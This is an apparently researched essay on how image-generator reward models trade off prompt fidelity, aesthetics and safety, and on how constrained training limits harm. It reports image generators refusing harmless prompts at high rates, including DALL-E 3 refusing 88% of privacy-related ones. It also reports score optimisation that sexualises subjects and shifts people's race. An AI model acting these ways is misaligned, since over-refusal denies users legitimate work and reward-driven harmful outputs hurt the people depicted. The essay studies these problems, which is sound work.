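Fitting weights to people's choices can by itself give safety this little weight, and nothing in the paper suggests that anyone decided it should count for so little.

A pair affects a question's weight in the regression only if its two images have different answers to that question. If both images are safe, the difference on every safety question is 0, so the pair doesn't affect the safety weights. The video tables suggest that almost no video pairs differed in safety. All four safety answers have a correlation of exactly 0.000 with preference, as we'd expect if every video in the 1,795 pairs had the same answers. The image correlations are around 0.1, so some image pairs differed in safety, but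 the tables don't show how many.

Rating instructions probably matter too, but they can't be the whole explanation. HPDv2's raters judged image quality and the match with the prompt, and their instructions didn't mention harm. But 20,000 of the 44,000 pairs came from ImageRewardDB, whose raters were told to prefer the less toxic image.

Overlap between the questions may explain more. On its own, "completely safe" predicts people's choices slightly better than "bright colours" does (correlations of 0.118 and 0.098). But a regression weight measures what a question adds once the others are included. A gory picture may also be dark, fragmented or hard to make out. If the questions about those flaws already predict that people will reject it, the safety questions add little.

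The team ruled out negative weights because some weights came out negative, which they put down to correlations among the answers. If two safety questions nearly always have the same answer, the fit can hardly distinguish weights of 0.05 and −0.03 from weights of 0.02 and 0, because both pairs add up to 0.02, and the rule excludes the first pair. A zero on one safety question may therefore mean only that a correlated question has taken over its weight, so the safety total of 0.027 is more informative than the four separate safety weights. The same may apply to the four questions about realistic detail, which all have zero weight although their correlations with preference run from 0.099 to 0.177.

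The weights and the correlations are published, but any explanation of the gap between them is an inference. The weights don't show that raters were indifferent to harm, since the raters may have rejected harmful images that were also ugly. Whatever the reason, a generator trained on the score loses at most 0.027 if it makes a picture more harmful without making it darker or messier.

A developer can find the problem by reading the weights, but not by testing how well the reward predicts people's choices. On HPDv2's test set, VisionReward's accuracy levels off at 81.3% once the regression has 4,000 pairs. If few test pairs depend on safety, a reward that left safety out would score about as well. The developer can also change the weights by hand. For example, the safety weights would have to be about 44 times as large to make the full safety range worth half the prompt fidelity range.

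### Estimating an exchange rate from outside

PickScore, HPSv3 and most other scorers have no such list of weights. A developer can still estimate their exchange rates by changing one attribute of an image, leaving everything else alone, and recording how much the score changes. The developer then does the same for a second attribute and divides one change by the other. For example, if removing one of two requested dogs lowers a score by 0.3 and brightening the colours raises it by 0.1, the missing dog affects the score three times as much as the brighter colours.

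An edit often changes more than the tester intended, so the experiment needs many images and some check for side effects. The result also holds only for images and prompts like those tested, because a network may respond differently to brightness in a portrait than in a landscape.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, applied the editing step to 100 photographs of faces. They used an editing network to change each of 40 attributes separately, such as age, lipstick or attractiveness, at four random strengths, then scored the resulting 16,000 images with seven models. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for four of the five models trained on human preferences, with correlations of 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For the fifth, ImageReward,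 the correlation was 0.30, behind three other attributes. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for the other two models, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

These correlations show how reliably the score follows the edit, but they don't yet give exchange rates, because even a perfectly correlated score could change by a trivial amount. The edits could also have improved the pictures in other ways, so the team checked HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two datasets. In both, its scores still had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings of attractiveness.

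Mannering and colleagues also compared attractiveness directly with prompt fidelity. They asked generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then used ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise a chosen score without changing the generator. After 20 steps of raising HPSv2.1, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0–1 scale, as judged by a separate classifier. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as an input, yet its average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the faces moved away from what the prompt asked for. Any penalty for lost fidelity was therefore smaller than the gains from other changes to the images. Some of those gains may have come from better lighting or sharpness rather than attractiveness.

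The bias seems to start with the raters. In the same paper, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They were told the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when they were asked to judge image fidelity or quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. This may help explain ImageReward's lower correlation, since its instructions to raters emphasized personal taste less.

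Once a developer measures an unwanted exchange rate, correcting it can be simple. Mannering and colleagues add to the score a term that depends only on attractiveness, and fit it so that the adjusted score carries little information about attractiveness. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. But the method requires a separate measure of attractiveness, so it works only for a bias that someone already suspects. VisionReward gives zero weight to both of its questions about whether a face is beautiful, though a prettier face could still raise the score through the other questions.

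### How scorers treat unsafe images

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether image scorers rate safe images above unsafe ones. It used human-checked pairs of one safe and one unsafe image. For violent or disturbing content, the team took a harmful prompt, had GPT-3.5 remove the one or two most toxic words, and generated an image from each version. For sexual content, they collected explicit images and used an inpainting model to cover the explicit areas with something that suited the scene.

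| Scorer | Accuracy on safety, leaving out ties | Accuracy, counting ties as errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 35.3% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 53.6% | 27.0% |
| PickScore | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| ImageReward | 38.7% | 24.9% |
| CLIP | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column, so PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scored the unsafe image higher more often than the safe one. GPT-4o's perfect result covers only the roughly one third of pairs in which it rated the two images differently. It rated the images as equal in the other pairs, which would teach a generator nothing about safety.

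Chen and colleagues' result doesn't mean that people's choices taught these scorers to favour harmful images, since CLIP, which learned from captions rather than preferences, did worse than all three. An unsafe image fits an unsafe prompt better, and covering part of a picture can leave visible traces, so prompt fidelity and image quality may both have favoured the unsafe image. In that case, the test measured an exchange rate, and any weight the scorers gave safety was too small to offset the other two. ImageReward's low result also shows that telling raters to consider harm doesn't guarantee that the resulting scorer will account for it.

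Another experiment deliberately changed how much safety counted relative to other qualities. In *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wu, Huang and Wei (2024) had GPT-4 Vision score images from 1 to 5 on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity (freedom from distortion) and harmlessness. They ranked the images by their average score and trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the rankings. They used this model to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, generated 1,000 images from unsafe prompts, and checked them with an automatic detector for sexual and other unsuitable content.

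| Reward used in training | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| VP-Score | 4.4% |
| VP-Score without the harmlessness marks | 20.2% |
| HPSv2 | 21.1% |
| PickScore | 22.3% |

Leaving out harmlessness raised the share of flagged images almost to the level of the two scorers trained on people's overall choices. The full version avoided this with little loss of accuracy. It predicted people's choices correctly 70.5% of the time on average across three datasets, compared with 71.3% for HPSv2. The experiment used one small generator and one detector, but the difference between 4.4% and 20.2% in 1,000 images is far too large to be sampling noise.

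GPT-4 Vision gave most images the top mark for harmlessness, so unsafe images were a minority in this data too. But Wu, Huang and Wei fixed the weights in advance. A one-point fall in harmlessness, however rare, lowers their average exactly as much as a one-point fall in prompt-following. VisionReward instead derived its weights from overall choices, which made the full range of safety worth about 1/87 of the range of prompt fidelity.

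### Nudity, race and gender

Later measurements suggest that some scorers in effect give safety a negative weight. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO to raise several scores on images from harmless prompts, such as a woman holding a cellphone. Raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. In the paper's examples, the people lose clothing and take up sexualised poses.

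PickScore's training data is a likely explanation. The Pick-a-Pic team banned users who generated explicit images, but *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) notes that the dataset still contains many explicit prompts and warns that fine-tuning on PickScore may produce explicit images even for ordinary prompts. When users asked for nudity, images with more of it matched their prompts better, and PickScore may have learned to favor nudity even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

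Some attributes should have an exchange rate of zero. If a prompt asks for a doctor, for example, the doctor's race shouldn't change the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this on sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the accompanying text was unflattering, such as "dishonest". When the text named an occupation, the scorers tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. They also scored men higher in many occupations where most workers are women, but didn't score women higher in occupations where most workers are men.

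VQAScore ranked images of White people highest when paired with positive descriptions and much lower when paired with negative ones. VisionReward multiplies VQAScore by 2.354, so if a person's race shifted VQAScore by 0.011, VisionReward's total would change as much as it does across the whole range from seriously harmful to completely safe.

These preferences also change who appears in the pictures. When images of people who were not White were optimized for a higher HPSv2 score, with prompts that didn't mention race, a classifier labelled 89.2% of the results White. For ImageReward, the figure was 76.1%. The classifier relied on CLIP, the network HPSv2 is built on, so part of the HPSv2 figure could reflect changes that affect the classifier's label without altering how a person looks. But ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and shows a similar drift.

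The human preferences used to train the scorers are less skewed than the scores. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, looked at pairs in which one image shows a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18, a split that would often occur by chance. Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on these datasets amplify the biases in them.

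Despite these findings, Ban and colleagues still train on PickScore in their 2026 work, alongside the scorer they built from Arena votes. While training the Arena scorer, they randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, which should make it less sensitive to features like VisionReward's bright colours. A computer can make those changes to any picture automatically, but doing the same for race or gender would take matched images of different people, which are much harder to produce.

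## When a gain on one criterion may make up for a loss on another

In VisionReward, a tiny gain in prompt fidelity is enough to offset serious harm. A heavier safety weight would increase the gain required, but a large enough gain could still offset the harm. Decision analysts call it compensation when a gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. Munda and Nardo point out that anyone who uses a weighted sum accepts that its components can completely substitute for one another. In a sustainability index built this way, economic growth can make up for any environmental destruction, and clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water.

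If scores run from 0 to 1 and safety has more than half the total weight, even perfect fidelity and aesthetics can't make up for a fall in safety from 1 to 0. They can still make up for smaller falls.

### When adding scores is legitimate

The standard condition for adding scores is mutual preferential independence, which Smith and Dyer (2021) explain for decision analysts in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*. It holds if, however the criteria are split into two groups, a person's preferences among scores on one group don't depend on where the scores on the other are fixed. For prompt fidelity, aesthetics and safety, this means that the tradeoff between any two doesn't depend on the level of the third. With three or more criteria, a sum can represent a person's preferences if and only if they meet this condition.

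A sum of separate scores for fidelity, aesthetics and safety probably can't capture many people's preferences about images. Suppose two images match the prompt equally well, but one is prettier (0.9 against 0.3 on aesthetics) and the other is slightly safer (1.0 against 0.9). If both show what the user asked for, a person might reasonably choose the prettier one. If both are far off the prompt, the extra beauty is of little use but the extra risk is as bad as before, so the same person might choose the safer one. No sum can reproduce a choice between beauty and safety that changes with fidelity, however the developer rescales the scores. A sum may still be a fair approximation when nearly all the images match their prompts about equally well.

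One option is to multiply the fidelity score by the aesthetics score and then add a safety term. Aesthetics then adds little to the reward when an image misses the prompt, while the safety term counts in full whatever the other two scores are.

Even when the condition holds, the raw scores may need to be transformed before they are added. Suppose someone values an image at fidelity × aesthetics × safety, and all the scores are above zero. These preferences are independent in the required sense because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithms of the scores should be added. In the four-image example, the sum of logarithms picks the middling image D, whereas an equally weighted sum of the raw scores picks A and B.

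Smith and Dyer show how easily an analyst can make this mistake. Their example is a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a function of spending. The person would naturally put the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 at 0.6, but the correct midpoint for a scale that will be added to others is 0.447. Adding scales built separately for each criterion requires further assumptions about how strongly people prefer one improvement to another. Developers of image rewards make those assumptions whenever they train separate scorers and add the results.

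### When the prompt asks for something harmful

Matching the prompt more closely normally makes an image better, but it usually makes the image worse if the prompt asks for a sexual image of a real person. Fidelity therefore seems to be a benefit for some prompts and a harm for others, which would rule out a weighted sum with a fixed positive weight on fidelity.

When a prompt asks for something harmful, a picture that keeps the harmless parts of the request, such as the setting and style, is still better than an equally safe one that ignores them. So fidelity should always raise the reward, and the safety score should account for the harm. This is right in principle, but it works only if the safety scorer catches all the harm and the safety score has enough weight to more than offset the gain from matching the harmful parts of the prompt.

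In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) changed the fidelity score instead. They average the difference between CLIP-style encodings of safe and unsafe descriptions to get a "safe" direction. If a prompt's encoding points the other way, they shift it towards safety and reward images for matching the shifted encoding. Harmless prompts keep the ordinary score.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this reward reduced the share of images that a classifier judged inappropriate from 48.9% to 18.1% on a standard set of risky prompts. Accuracy on GenEval rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, though the training data included more than 7,000 prompts of the kind GenEval uses. On ordinary photo captions, similarity between image and caption hardly changed, but FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, worsened from 37 to 52.

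They also tried multiplying the CLIP score by −1 on harmful prompts. Harmful content nearly vanished, but FID on those prompts rose from 91 to 167, compared with 99 for the shifted prompts. A reversed score rewards any picture unlike the prompt, including an incoherent one. That run also had no harmless prompts to keep image quality from degrading, so the reversed sign may not be the only cause.

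### Alternatives to a sum

Several other rules limit or forbid compensation. The table applies them to the four images from the first example, with equal weights where a rule needs weights. Here f, a and s are an image's scores on prompt fidelity, aesthetics and safety.

| Rule | Calculation | A and B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (f + a + s)/3 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.700 | A and B |
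| Geometric mean | (f × a × s)^(1/3) | 0.646 | 0.525 | 0.671 | D |
| Minimum | lowest of f, a and s | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | D |
| Safety threshold, then sum | (f + a)/2 if s is at least 0.5 | 0.60 | excluded | 0.55 | A and B |
| Strict priority for safety | highest s, with ties going to the higher (f + a)/2 | 1.0, then 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.0, then 0.55 | A and B |
| Outranking with a veto | comparison of each pair | tied | outranked | tied | A, B and D |

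The geometric mean, which the UNDP adopted for the Human Development Index, favours balanced images. With equal weights, one unit of fidelity is worth a/f units of aesthetics. That is a third of a unit for the faithful image A and three units for the unfaithful image B, which is why D wins. However, the geometric mean gives less protection against harm than people might expect. In a weighted version, each score gets its weight as an exponent. If fidelity and aesthetics share the rest of the weight equally, the unsafe image C still wins whenever safety has less than about 21% of the weight, compared with 24% for the sum.

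The geometric mean is oversensitive to scores near zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 on one criterion raises the total by 26%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 raises it by 0.7%, so small errors in low scores can decide the result. A score of exactly zero makes the total zero, whatever the other scores are. The geometric mean also needs scales with a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack.

Using the lowest score as the reward rules out compensation, since gains on other criteria can't raise it. But it also ignores large improvements on those criteria. An image with perfect fidelity and safety and an aesthetics score of 0.55 only ties with D, although it's much more faithful and no worse in any other way. This reward also treats safety and aesthetics scores of 0.55 as equally serious, which makes sense only if someone has matched the two scales.

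With a safety threshold, the developer discards every image below the cut-off and adds up the other scores for the rest. Any cut-off above 0.2 removes C. However, a tiny difference in safety scores can then decide whether an image is kept. With a cut-off of 0.5, a superb image that scores 0.49 for safety is discarded, while one that scores 0.51 is treated as no worse than a perfectly safe image. Learned scorers aren't accurate enough to reliably tell 0.49 from 0.51.

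Strict priority compares safety first and uses the other criteria only to break ties. It works in the example because A, B and D all have a safety score of exactly 1.0. Real scorers return numbers like 0.9981 and 0.9984, so exact ties almost never happen, and fidelity and aesthetics would almost never affect the result. Rounding the safety scores would create more ties, but each rounding boundary would be another arbitrary threshold.

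Outranking methods compare options in pairs. The best-known family is ELECTRE, which the French decision analyst Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. In its simplest form, one image outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria that carry enough of the weight, say 60%, and is not worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the veto. Suppose the only veto is a gap of 0.5 on safety. A and B then outrank C, because each is at least as good as C on two of the three criteria. C is better than D on two criteria but doesn't outrank it, because C's safety is 0.8 lower. A, B and D all outrank one another, so they tie.

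Without the veto, A outranks C, C outranks D, and D ties with A. Full cycles are possible too. Take three images with these scores:

| Image | Prompt fidelity | Aesthetics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose image X beats image Y on fidelity and aesthetics, Y beats image Z on fidelity and safety, and Z beats X on aesthetics and safety. If the gaps are too small for any veto, majority rule can't identify a best image. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that majority rules often produce such cycles. An outranking method also doesn't produce a score that reinforcement learning could increase. A developer could use its pairwise results as training pairs for DPO, but a cycle would train the generator on contradictory preferences.

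### The case for treating safety as a constraint

A constraint decides which images are eligible before anyone adds up their other merits. The argument for handling safety this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a weighted sum, gains in fidelity and beauty can make up for losses of safety.
2. For some harms, no gain in fidelity or beauty should make up for them.
3. A generator trained to raise a score will learn to make whatever trades raise it.
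4. Therefore the score should offer no such trade for those harms, and images that cause them should be ineligible however good they are otherwise.

The first premise is a matter of algebra, except when the safety weight is very large. The second is a moral claim, and it's hard to deny for the worst images. Good lighting or an exact match to the request doesn't make a sexual image of a real child any more acceptable. The better picture also benefits the user while someone else suffers the harm, so the gain doesn't compensate the person harmed. The third premise is too strong if training is short or the generator can't make such images, but a developer would be unwise to rely on either.

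The argument for a hard limit applies only to severe harms, but a safety score also covers much milder ones. A history teacher who wants an accurate picture of a medieval battle may reasonably accept some blood, and most people would want a generator to make that trade. A single cut-off either forbids the picture or gives the blood no penalty. It seems better to set a hard limit for severe harm and keep milder harm in the sum, with a deliberately chosen weight.

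A deeper objection to strict priority for safety is that any reduction in risk, however small, would justify any loss of fidelity. Every useful generator carries some risk, so the best one under this rule would produce only blank images. A threshold avoids that, but whoever sets it has to consider how much fidelity and how many legitimate requests would be lost under a stricter limit, so the tradeoff moves from the individual image to the choice of limit. That is still an improvement, since people can argue about "at most one harmful image in a thousand" much more easily than about a safety weight of 0.24.

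Over-blocking is the main practical drawback. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it. Systems that responded safely to a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The web version of DALL-E 3 refused 88% of the harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused none. Cheng and colleagues selected prompts likely to trigger refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

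Newer generators still differ widely in how often they return no image. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, sent them 1,831 neutral descriptions of everyday scenes derived from known stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly ones related to race, religion or profession. The figure for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was 0.3%. The test used no harmful prompts, so it can't show whether Google's stricter behaviour also prevents more harm.

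Refusing legitimate requests harms people who did nothing wrong, and a limit on harmful images alone gives a developer no reason to avoid these refusals. The developer can add a second limit on them.

### Training with a limit on harm

Developers can build a limit directly into training. Let r be the reward for an image and h its harm score. The generator should

maximise E[r] subject to E[h] ≤ ε,

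where E means the average over prompts and images, and ε is the limit. The usual method introduces a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and trains the generator to raise

E[r] − λ(E[h] − ε).

The limit ε is a constant, so for any fixed λ the generator is simply training on r − λh, which is a weighted sum. The multiplier is an exchange rate: it states how much reward a unit of harm costs. The difference is that nobody chooses it in advance. After each training step, the system measures the recent average harm H and updates

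λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − ε)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price of harm rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it's below. If the generator stays under the limit without any pressure, λ drops to zero.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for a language model with fixed reward and harm scorers and a penalty for drifting from the original model, the search over all possible models reduces to a search for the best value of one number, λ. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) constrain every criterion. They change a diffusion model as little as possible while keeping the average of each reward above its own minimum.

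A limit on average harm restricts how often a generator produces harmful images but doesn't rule them out, as images A and C show. Let the reward be the average of fidelity and aesthetics, and let harm be 1 minus safety. C then has a reward of 0.85 and a harm of 0.8, while A has a reward of 0.6 and no harm. Suppose a generator can produce either image for any prompt, and the limit on average harm is 0.02. It earns the highest average reward by producing C for one prompt in forty and A for the rest, because 0.8/40 is exactly 0.02. During training, the multiplier settles at 0.25/0.8, or 0.3125, the value at which A and C have equal scores. This is the same exchange rate that made them tie in the weighted sum.

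This generator meets its limit but still makes a seriously unsafe image for one prompt in forty, in exchange for a rise in average reward from 0.600 to 0.606. A limit ten times stricter would make C ten times rarer but wouldn't eliminate it. The average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. An average of 1% could mean a 1% risk on every prompt or certain harm on one prompt in a hundred.

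Limiting harm in every image would address this, but it is hard to train. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), also about language models, argues that such a rule makes training brittle because it depends on the worst possible output. The paper keeps the limit on average harm and replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above that limit.

### When the scorer gets the average wrong

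A scorer can rank images well even if its average score is wrong, but training then enforces a different limit from the one the developer set. If the scorer overstates harm by b on average, limiting its average score to ε limits the real rate of harm to ε − b.

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, demonstrated this on a vision-language model that answers requests about images. Han set two limits of 10%, one on harmful help and one on refusals of legitimate requests, each with its own multiplier. On legitimate requests in the training data, the scorer's average refusal probability was 18%, when the true rate was 2%. With that 16-point error, even a model that never refused would have scored above the 10% refusal limit. The refusal multiplier therefore kept climbing and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

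Han corrected the scorer's averages with a few hundred labelled examples. The table gives averages over three training runs on prompts Han kept out of training.

| Training | Harmful responses | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with the raw scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The limits roughly halved the harm, but refusals of legitimate requests rose. That rise was measured on only 100 requests, and on a larger set of 400 the refusal rate was at most 2%.

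The corrected model still gave harmful responses to 12.8% of prompts from a different benchmark, down from 28.9% without limits. The 10% limit applied to the average over the training prompts, so it doesn't guarantee the same rate on a harder set.

Han also found a fault in how training uses the multiplier λ. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several outputs for the same prompt and divides their differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. For a harmful prompt, the reward with its penalty is 1 − (1 + λ)h. The factor (1 + λ) scales the differences and the standard deviation equally, so it cancels, and increasing λ has no effect on those prompts. Leaving out the division, or dividing each objective's reward differences by their own standard deviation before applying λ, restores the effect.

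### Limits on image generators

Karnik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Away from Memorization*, applied constrained training to image generation to limit the copying of training pictures, which can infringe copyright or expose private photographs. They left Stable Diffusion 1.4 unchanged and trained a small controller that adjusts the encoded prompt at each denoising step. They trained the controller to maximise the match between image and prompt, as measured by CLIP, and used a learned multiplier to penalise it when the predicted risk of copying was too high.

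On prompts known to trigger copying, a controller trained with a limit on average predicted risk lowered the score for similarity to the original training picture from 0.636 to 0.230. A controller trained without that constraint reached only 0.500, so most of the improvement came from the constraint. The CLIP match fell from 0.313 to 0.291, though part of that drop may be harmless, because a copied picture matches its own caption unusually well. On 1,000 ordinary captions, it fell only from 0.312 to 0.308. The controller changes the picture instead of refusing the request, so the loss is in fidelity. Karnik and colleagues note that keeping predicted risk low doesn't guarantee that no copying occurs.

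Some loss of fidelity on risky prompts is unavoidable, and *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) proves a lower bound on it. If a generator's images for a prompt have an average harm of u and a developer wants it to be at most τ, the new distribution of images must differ from the old one by at least u − τ in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of images. For example, if 60% of the images for a prompt are harmful and the limit is 5%, at least 55% of the probability has to move to other images. Nothing needs to change for a prompt that already meets the limit, so any damage to harmless prompts is a fault of the method.

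Their system comes close to this ideal without retraining the generator. A language model rewrites a risky prompt into a nearby safer one, the generator makes an image from it, and a vision-language model checks the image against the threshold τ. If the image fails, the system tries again. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate images on one test set of unsafe prompts fell from 51% to 4%. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score barely changed, from 33.42 to 33.36, and the system left 97.7% of the captions unchanged.

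The system rewrites requests instead of refusing them, so a user who asks for something harmful gets a different picture. When the harmful part is the whole point of the request, the picture may keep little of what the user asked for. For 3.6% of prompts, no picture passed the check within the allowed number of attempts, and the system returned the last one anyway. If it refused those requests, every image it returned would meet the threshold, at least by the checker's scores, but it would refuse 3.6% of the prompts in that set.

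## Whether one number can represent what people want from an image

A developer who finds a weighted sum too crude can still train on a single number, so objections to adding scores don't by themselves rule out using one score. The developer can instead take the geometric mean or the minimum of the three scores, or train a large network to learn a far more complicated rule for combining them.

The strongest case for a single score rests on a theorem that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s. It implies that if a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, some function gives every image a number, with higher numbers for better images and equal numbers for ties. Completeness means that, of any two images, the person prefers one or likes both equally. Transitivity means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Continuity means that if X is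 better than Y, any image close enough to X is also better than Y.

Preferences over digital images don't need to be continuous for one score to represent them, because a picture with a fixed number of pixels and colours can take only finitely many forms. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables*, show how to build a score for any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set. The first image gets 0, and the others are scored one at a time. An image that ties with an earlier one gets the same score. An image that beats all the earlier ones gets one point more than the highest score so far, an image that loses to all of them gets one point less than the lowest, and any other image gets a score midway between those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking. Nobody could do this for every possible picture, but the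 method proves that the score exists. Such a score could represent someone whose choice between beauty and safety changes with prompt fidelity, which no sum of separate scores for the three can do.

Debreu's theorem covers only the order of the images. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100, but reinforcement learning raises the average score, which depends on the scale. A generator that makes the best and worst images equally often averages 2 on the first scale and 50.5 on the second, while one that always makes the middle image averages 2 on both. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) worked out when maximising an average reward captures a person's goals. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the person's preferences must satisfy the four axioms, including completeness, that von Neumann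 and Morgenstern set out for choices under uncertainty, plus a fifth about rewards spread over time.

### Where the premises fail

Completeness is easy to doubt. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. In the four-image example, A was faithful but ugly and B was beautiful but off the prompt. Someone who can't choose between them may like them equally. Making A slightly sharper tests this, because if the two were equal, the person should now prefer A. If the person still can't choose, A and B weren't equal, and no score can represent the person's preferences.

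A rating app that offers only a choice or a tie can't record this. In practice, though, the loss seems small. A generator has to return something, and if neither image is better, returning either one is no mistake. Often the person just doesn't know how the image will be used. B's looks matter more for a poster and A's accuracy matters more for a textbook, so a reward model given the purpose could rank them.

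Strict priority for safety, where a safer image always ranks higher however ugly it is, violates continuity. If safety and aesthetic scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no single number can represent this ranking. At each safety level, the prettiest image must get a higher number than the ugliest, so each level covers a stretch of the number line. These stretches can't overlap, because the prettiest image at one level must still get a lower number than the ugliest image at any safer level. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, which is impossible because there are more safety levels than fractions.

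Because computers round numbers, a single reward can give safety strict priority over fidelity and aesthetics. If safety scores come in steps of 0.0001 and the average of fidelity and aesthetics runs from 0 to 1, a weighted sum with a safety weight just above 10,000 ranks images exactly as strict priority would. The sum is therefore just as oversensitive to tiny differences in safety scores.

### The "reward is enough" dispute

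In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and plan for winter. They argue that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. It can also come from human feedback, even when the goal is "I'll know it when I see it".

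The best argument for using a single score is that it can be learned from human feedback. People struggle to describe what makes a picture good, but they can easily choose between two pictures, and a score fitted to their choices can reflect qualities that no developer thought to list.

"Reward is enough" suggests that intelligence could emerge under many different rewards, even one for collecting round pebbles, because maximizing them in a complex world would require it. This main hypothesis is less helpful for an image generator, because the developer cares which pictures it makes. Two rewards could both produce highly skilled generators, but one of those generators might undress people in the images it makes.

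Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can't select every good tradeoff, such as the middling image D, and that strict priority has no scalar representation. Neither point rules out a single number for images, because the geometric mean selects D and rounding the scores lets one number represent strict priority.

Their argument about changing goals is stronger. A system that has seen only a combined reward has no basis for adapting when priorities change, but one that has learned about each objective separately can apply new weights. They also expect designers to get the tradeoffs wrong at first, and separate objectives help reviewers identify which tradeoff caused a bad result. If a company with a separate safety scorer tightens its policy on gore, it can raise that scorer's weight and retrain the generator. A company using only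 PickScore would have to collect new human choices between images or add a safety scorer.

Silver and colleagues could reply that a generator still has to settle on one image. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with several rewards needs some way to decide between them, so both positions are compatible with a single ranking when the image is chosen. But Vamplew and colleagues establish that the developer should keep the separate scores used to produce that ranking.

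### Goals that no score for single images can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider goals that depend on an agent's average reward on each of several criteria. They prove that a single reward can put all possible agents in the same order as such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of the averages. Apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can rank agents by their lowest average, by strict priority among the criteria, or by one average subject to a minimum on another.

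Averaging a single score per image cannot always reproduce a ranking of generators by their lowest average across criteria. Suppose image A scores 0.9 on fidelity and 0.3 on aesthetics, while image B scores 0.3 on fidelity and 0.9 on aesthetics. A generator that always makes A ties with one that always makes B, because each has a lowest average of 0.3. A generator that makes each image half the time ranks higher, because it averages 0.6 on both criteria. But a single score that ties the first two generators must give A and B the same number, so the mixed generator also averages that number and all three tie.

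The theorem doesn't rule out non-linear rewards. A developer can train on the lowest of each image's three scores, which is an ordinary single reward. The theorem's limitation applies to goals about a generator's averages, such as keeping average harm below 2%. In the earlier example with that 2% cap, the multiplier settled where images A and C tied. With the multiplier fixed there, a generator that makes the unsafe image C for one prompt in forty scores exactly the same as one that makes it every time. The system therefore has to keep adjusting the multiplier to enforce the cap.

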